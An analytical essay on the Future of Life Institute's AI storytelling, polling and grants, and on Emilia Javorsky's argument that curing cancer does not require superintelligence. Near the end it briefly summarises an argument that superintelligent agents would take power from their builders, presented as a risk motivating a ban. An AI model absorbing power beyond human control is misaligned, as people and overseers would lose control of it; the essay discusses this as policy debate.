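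*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018), the closest research to *Slaughterbots*, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, but this could be because people who dislike killer robots enjoy films in which the robots are the villains. An experiment within the survey gets around this problem by reminding some respondents of popular culture before asking for their views. Among heavy consumers of science fiction, the reminder strengthened the link between seeing the films and opposing the weapons. So films may supply ideas that people use when reminded of them, which is a more modest effect than changing their minds.

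Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested warnings about AI itself in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This result is good for FLI, which critics have often accused of drawing attention away from those harms. But a headline takes a few seconds to read and has no characters or plot, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether spending an hour with a story set in 2045 would make anyone more hopeful, or whether that hope would last a week.

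None of these researchers tested FLI's own material, and FLI does not appear to have published a test either. FLI could easily run one by randomly assigning a couple of thousand people to watch *Slaughterbots*, read the Tool AI scenario, do both or do neither, and then asking for their views on AI that day and again a month later. This would also show whether the warning and the hopeful story work better together. The test would cost a tiny fraction of the budget for FLI's Protect What's Human campaign.

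The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published a February 2026 poll that gave 1,004 likely voters in the United States pairs of opposing statements about AI. The most popular of its principles, that humanity must remain in control of AI, got 83%, but the opposing statement was never likely to appeal to many people. The poll also came before the declaration's release and did not measure whether stories changed anyone's opinion. If its results are even roughly right, though, most voters already agree with FLI on the basics, so stories would be more useful for making people care enough to act than for changing their minds.

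### Hope as advocacy

An organization that pays for optimistic stories can mislead people, even if every writer is sincere. Writers know what the funder wants, gloomy entries don't win, and the audience sees only futures in which the hard problems were solvable. The stories can also work as advocacy, even if no one planned it. FLI campaigns against building superintelligence and wants AI to remain a tool, so a collection that includes an attractive Tool AI future helps that campaign.

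FLI responds that it does not endorse any one world. It repeated this in the notes to every podcast episode, and Foresight wrote that its scenarios were not the official position of anyone who had contributed. FLI's response is convincing for the podcast. The winning worlds differ on almost everything, including whether there should be one AGI or more than a thousand, so FLI could not have endorsed them all. But it chose the ground rules and the judges, and a disclaimer about individual worlds doesn't cover those choices.

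The declaration has no such disclaimer. One of its principles is that AI should not have personhood, and Aguirre called the document a "North Star" for the movement. In 2023 FLI gave an hour of its podcast to the Nairobi team, whose AGIs are "digital persons", but it now campaigns against the future the team described.

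## Does Javorsky think a good future needs superintelligence?

Javorsky doesn't think a good future needs superintelligence. She thinks that AI built for particular problems, together with better data and institutions, could deliver most of what people hope to get from it. In 2024 she argued that the race to build ever more general AI would give too much power to too few people. In 2026 she challenged the most popular justification for that race, that superintelligence will cure cancer.

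### Power

Javorsky described her worries about power in a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*. She argues that a company whose AI could do most jobs would control labor as well as capital, because it could supply the workforce itself. It could also lobby against rules it disliked, as she thinks big tech already does, and use AI companions to influence what people pay attention to and how they feel. Workers have some leverage today because employers need them, and AI could take that away.

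Javorsky doesn't think a good future requires superintelligence, or even AGI. She blames the concentration of power on the few companies that build very large general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and believes other kinds of AI could spread power out. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* supports her criticism of these companies but suggests she is too hopeful about other kinds of AI. According to the institute, long before chatbots, automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice were concentrating power among the organizations that used them. Those systems were narrow tools, so power could still become concentrated in a world without general-purpose AI.

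Javorsky also fears a global monoculture. She has noticed that AI image generators keep producing the same vaguely cyberpunk look, and she worries that systems trained mostly in English and tuned in the San Francisco Bay Area will narrow people's values in a similar way. Image styles are weak evidence about values, but the worry explains why she won't prescribe a single utopia. People want different things, and she thinks a good future has to leave them a choice.

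Javorsky calls open-source AI, which some people see as the solution, helpful but not sufficient. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organizations can build one. The big technology companies also grew enormous even though open-source software was available. And a company can give a model away for its own advantage. In her example, Meta earned its money from products like Facebook and Instagram, which free AI could improve, while the free models hurt rivals that were trying to sell theirs. She still wants models to be as open as is safe, because academics and safety researchers need them.

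In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a research commons that would give top researchers from many institutions the resources to do frontier research in the open. If somebody paid for it, the commons would answer Javorsky's objection about cost, but not her objection to the race, since a strong new competitor could push the companies to go faster. Konwinski thinks openness makes AI safer because more people can find the mistakes. That helps with mistakes that people can fix in time, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

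Javorsky's own remedies include antitrust law, strict liability for harm, publicly owned AI and limits on how much computing power one organization can use. Her historical model is the early Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which faced a market full of toxic products and false claims and made companies show that their products were safe. She also likes the idea of a loyal AI assistant, which FLI had explored at its 2019 summit. Yelizarova was working on another proposal, in which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits with the world. Javorsky thinks the promise has to come early because she sees little evidence that people who control abundance choose to give it away.

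Javorsky still calls herself "deeply techno-optimistic", and in her academic research she studies how to make people more resistant to radiation, partly so that they can travel in space. She rejects the idea that any technological future, good or bad, is inevitable. Her optimism is also a reason for caution, because she thinks a monopoly or a digital dictatorship would end the competition that produces new inventions.

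### The power grants

The interview promoted the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. FLI offered up to $4 million in total and expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000, far more than the $15,000 grants it announced on the day it released the interview. FLI invited work on public AI, loyal assistants and new ways to share income. It discouraged proposals that dismissed safety, equated wide access to AI with democracy, or would transfer power to AI systems.

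Many of the 13 projects FLI funded investigate the problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is reporting on how AI developers gain influence, and CalMatters and The Markup are tracking their lobbying and campaign contributions. Formation Research is modeling how a power structure could become permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI are working out when national security should affect antitrust cases against AI companies. The Center for AI Safety is soliciting research on safeguards that users can't easily strip out of open models, which would remove one of the main objections to releasing them.

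OpenMined's project comes closest to the new structures Javorsky asked for. It is a prototype that lets news organizations and other data owners keep control of their material and get paid for each query. But none of the projects FLI describes would build a public AI or a loyal assistant. Good journalism and better antitrust policy may restrain the companies, but people would still have to use the companies' products.

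### Cancer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, responds that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to cures. Her father died of esophageal cancer. After his diagnosis, she found that the five-year survival rate was 20%. When she checked again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

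Javorsky expects cancer treatments to be individualized because cancer is many diseases, and even the cells within one tumor can have different mutations. Biologists have found cancer to be more complicated as they have learned more about it, and their list of its "hallmarks" grew from six in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she said the realistic hope is to turn cancer into something people can live with, as many do with diabetes.

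She then argues that the data AI would need often don't exist. Biology has no short list of rules from which a computer could work everything out, so AI has to learn from measurements. But doctors mostly measure people who are already sick, and hospitals keep electronic records that suit billing better than research. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), she contrasted this with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold could learn from a database that scientists had spent decades filling with known proteins and their structures, and no such database exists for cancer.

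Even a promising drug needs trials, which require patients and time. COVID symptoms appear within about ten days of infection, so a vaccine trial can produce results quickly, while many cancer trials have to follow people for five or six years. AI can propose thousands of new drugs, but it can't create more patients to test them on. Javorsky says 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in humans. The few that succeed may still be unaffordable. CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers immune cells to attack a cancer, can cost more than $400,000 per patient.

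Money is limited, so Javorsky concludes that it should go to the AI tools that already help, to better measurement, and to fixing the institutions. She compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private markets will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The comparison doesn't show how much money cancer research has lost to AI, because much of that spending also pays for chatbots and programming tools that people use now, and investors who gave up on AI might not fund cancer research instead.

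Some of her evidence for stalled progress is also weak. She said medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, but the Center for Humane Technology added a correction to the interview noting that the paper behind this figure gives no method. It also corrected her claim that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, citing hepatitis C and some leukemias. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991 rather than staying flat, partly because fewer people smoke and doctors catch some cancers earlier. This decline undermines her claim that progress has stalled, but it fits her view that a lot of progress doesn't depend on brilliant discoveries.

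### From bottleneck to remedy

Javorsky's clearest example of a bottleneck is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and announced in 2020. Patients still can't get it, and she blames the economics. People take antibiotics for a short time, and doctors hold new ones in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, so a company could spend heavily on trials and sell very little. A smarter AI might find more antibiotics like halicin, but they would face the same problem.

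*The Roadmap Forward*, the practical part of the essay, proposes that governments and philanthropists fund trials of such drugs when companies won't. AI would help make those trials cheaper, and a non-profit accelerator would take good but unprofitable drugs through FDA approval. The accelerator is meant for cancer drugs, which can fail for similar reasons. Javorsky's example is tanespimycin, which was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify.

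Halicin is an imperfect example because nobody knows yet whether it would be a good medicine. The 2020 research tested it on bacteria and in mice, and Javorsky herself warns that most treatments that work in mice fail in people. She therefore goes too far when she says that the science isn't what stopped it. But the economic problem is real, and her remedy would at least pay for further testing.

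The rest of the roadmap lists companies and laboratories that already use AI for jobs like predicting whether a drug will be toxic. It calls for more screening and prevention, and for a national database that links patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. It also names ten obstacles to medical progress. For instance, a drug that works very well for 30% of patients can fail a trial that measures only the average effect, so Javorsky wants trials to identify those patients early. She would also let the FDA approve more drugs conditionally on early evidence, as long as it required follow-up trials and quickly withdrew the drugs that failed. She admits that shorter trials are more likely to miss rare side effects.

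She writes that "a promise without a plan is a lie", but the roadmap is closer to an agenda than a plan. It includes a request for readers to help refine it, and reformers have struggled for decades with several of its goals, such as paying hospitals and drug companies for results. This is a problem for her whole argument, because even if intelligence isn't the main bottleneck, adding more of it may be easier than reforming American healthcare.

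FLI promoted the essay with a meme contest. According to *New AI vs. Cancer essay + meme contest*, anyone whose meme about the essay's ideas got 1,000 likes on X or Instagram would receive a $100 gift card, with $500 for the most-liked meme and $250 for the team's favorite. The audio version, Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer*, lasts more than two hours, so a shorter format made sense. But a meme about tech executives will usually get more likes than one about clinical trial design.

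### Could more intelligence remove the bottlenecks?

Amodei had anticipated part of this criticism. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he listed slow experiments and missing data among the things that limit even a very intelligent system. But he expected AI to design and direct experiments and invent new ways to measure what happens in the body, not just analyze existing data. On this view, missing data is partly a problem that intelligence can solve, as it did when the invention of sequencing let biologists read genomes.

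He has also argued that AI will produce much better drugs and that regulators should be ready to approve them faster. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* contrasts this with the view of Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development. She points out that a better drug doesn't shorten the wait for results, since it still takes five years to learn whether patients stay in remission that long.

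Teslo is right about long-term outcomes, but trials can sometimes show sooner that a very effective drug works. About four in five people with esophageal cancer die within five years, many of them in the first year or two. If a new drug saved nearly all of them, doctors would notice long before five years had passed. Testing a drug to prevent cancer in healthy people would be much harder to speed up, because most of them wouldn't become ill for many years even without it.

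Both sides want better surrogate biomarkers, which are measurements, such as blood tests, that show early whether a treatment is working. Javorsky calls developing them the most valuable technical problem in medicine. AI could help find the markers, but researchers would still have to check them against what eventually happens to patients. She thinks full validation would take at least one complete cycle of the disease, which for a slow cancer could take up most of Amodei's five to ten years. Researchers could save some time by using old records and stored samples. The UK Biobank, for example, has followed 500,000 people for about two decades.

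Robots could run more experiments, but they are still clumsy. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that no machine can yet reproduce the human hand, and lab work involves handling wriggling mice and making constant small judgments. Superintelligence might help design better robots, but someone would still have to build them.

By mid-2026, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market. Machine learning did help with a Moderna cancer vaccine, but work on the vaccine had started well before ChatGPT came out. Drugs take so long to develop that those in late trials began with much weaker AI, so their record is weak evidence of what today's systems can do, let alone a superintelligence.

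The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the most direct reply to the essay, *F Cancer*. He agrees with Javorsky about incentives and Silicon Valley's naivety, but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He wants AI that can reason much more deeply about chemistry and biology. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer research program, took a middle position several months before the essay appeared. He told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

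Javorsky accepts that AI could greatly accelerate mathematics and physics, where the basic rules are known. A computer can check a proof without testing anything on patients or waiting to see whether they recover. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that it can solve extremely hard problems when it has everything it needs, but they don't show that it can work out facts about the body that no one has measured.

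Javorsky says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in computer chips. This argument looks weaker because her estimate is for brute force, which clever mathematics often makes unnecessary. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating every step of the folding. But it had to learn that shortcut from data, so better algorithms would not remove the need for measurement.

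### Unnecessary, or no help?

Javorsky argues that we can make great progress against cancer without superintelligence. She also argues that superintelligence wouldn't help much, because its powers in medicine would be "severely constrained". Her case for the first claim is strong. AI already helps to read mammograms and predict toxicity, and many of her reforms would save lives without any new AI. The second claim is much less certain. Slow trials and missing data would limit a superintelligence, but it could still be far faster than we are.

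Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so if superintelligence really could bring a complete cure forward by even one year, many more people would die without it. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that we can have the cures without the risks, but her route avoids those extra deaths only if it is at least as fast, which she hasn't shown. Her advice on data is sound either way, since a superintelligence would also need good measurements of human biology.

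Another argument for caution doesn't depend on how fast Javorsky's route is. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would wait a little longer for a cure if this let people approach powerful AI more carefully. Her position is more secure than Javorsky's because it would still hold if superintelligence turned out to be very good at medicine.

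### FLI's stand against superintelligence

FLI's official position is based mostly on the danger of superintelligence. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The prohibition is conditional, so someone could sign the statement and still hope for superintelligence one day.

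FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because people who didn't support the status quo may be undecided or may want a race with more rules.

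Javorsky's cancer essay gives the Statement a reason it needs for thinking that people could wait without giving up the benefits. Aguirre made a similar point at the launch when he said many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, and contrasted these with AI designed to replace people. The Tool AI scenario in *AI Pathways* describes what his preferred future might look like.

Javorsky worries that a few companies will win the AI race and control everyone else. Aguirre goes further in "Control Inversion", arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them, so the winners would lose control too. Javorsky's fear applies to the AI we already have, so a ban on superintelligence wouldn't address much of it.
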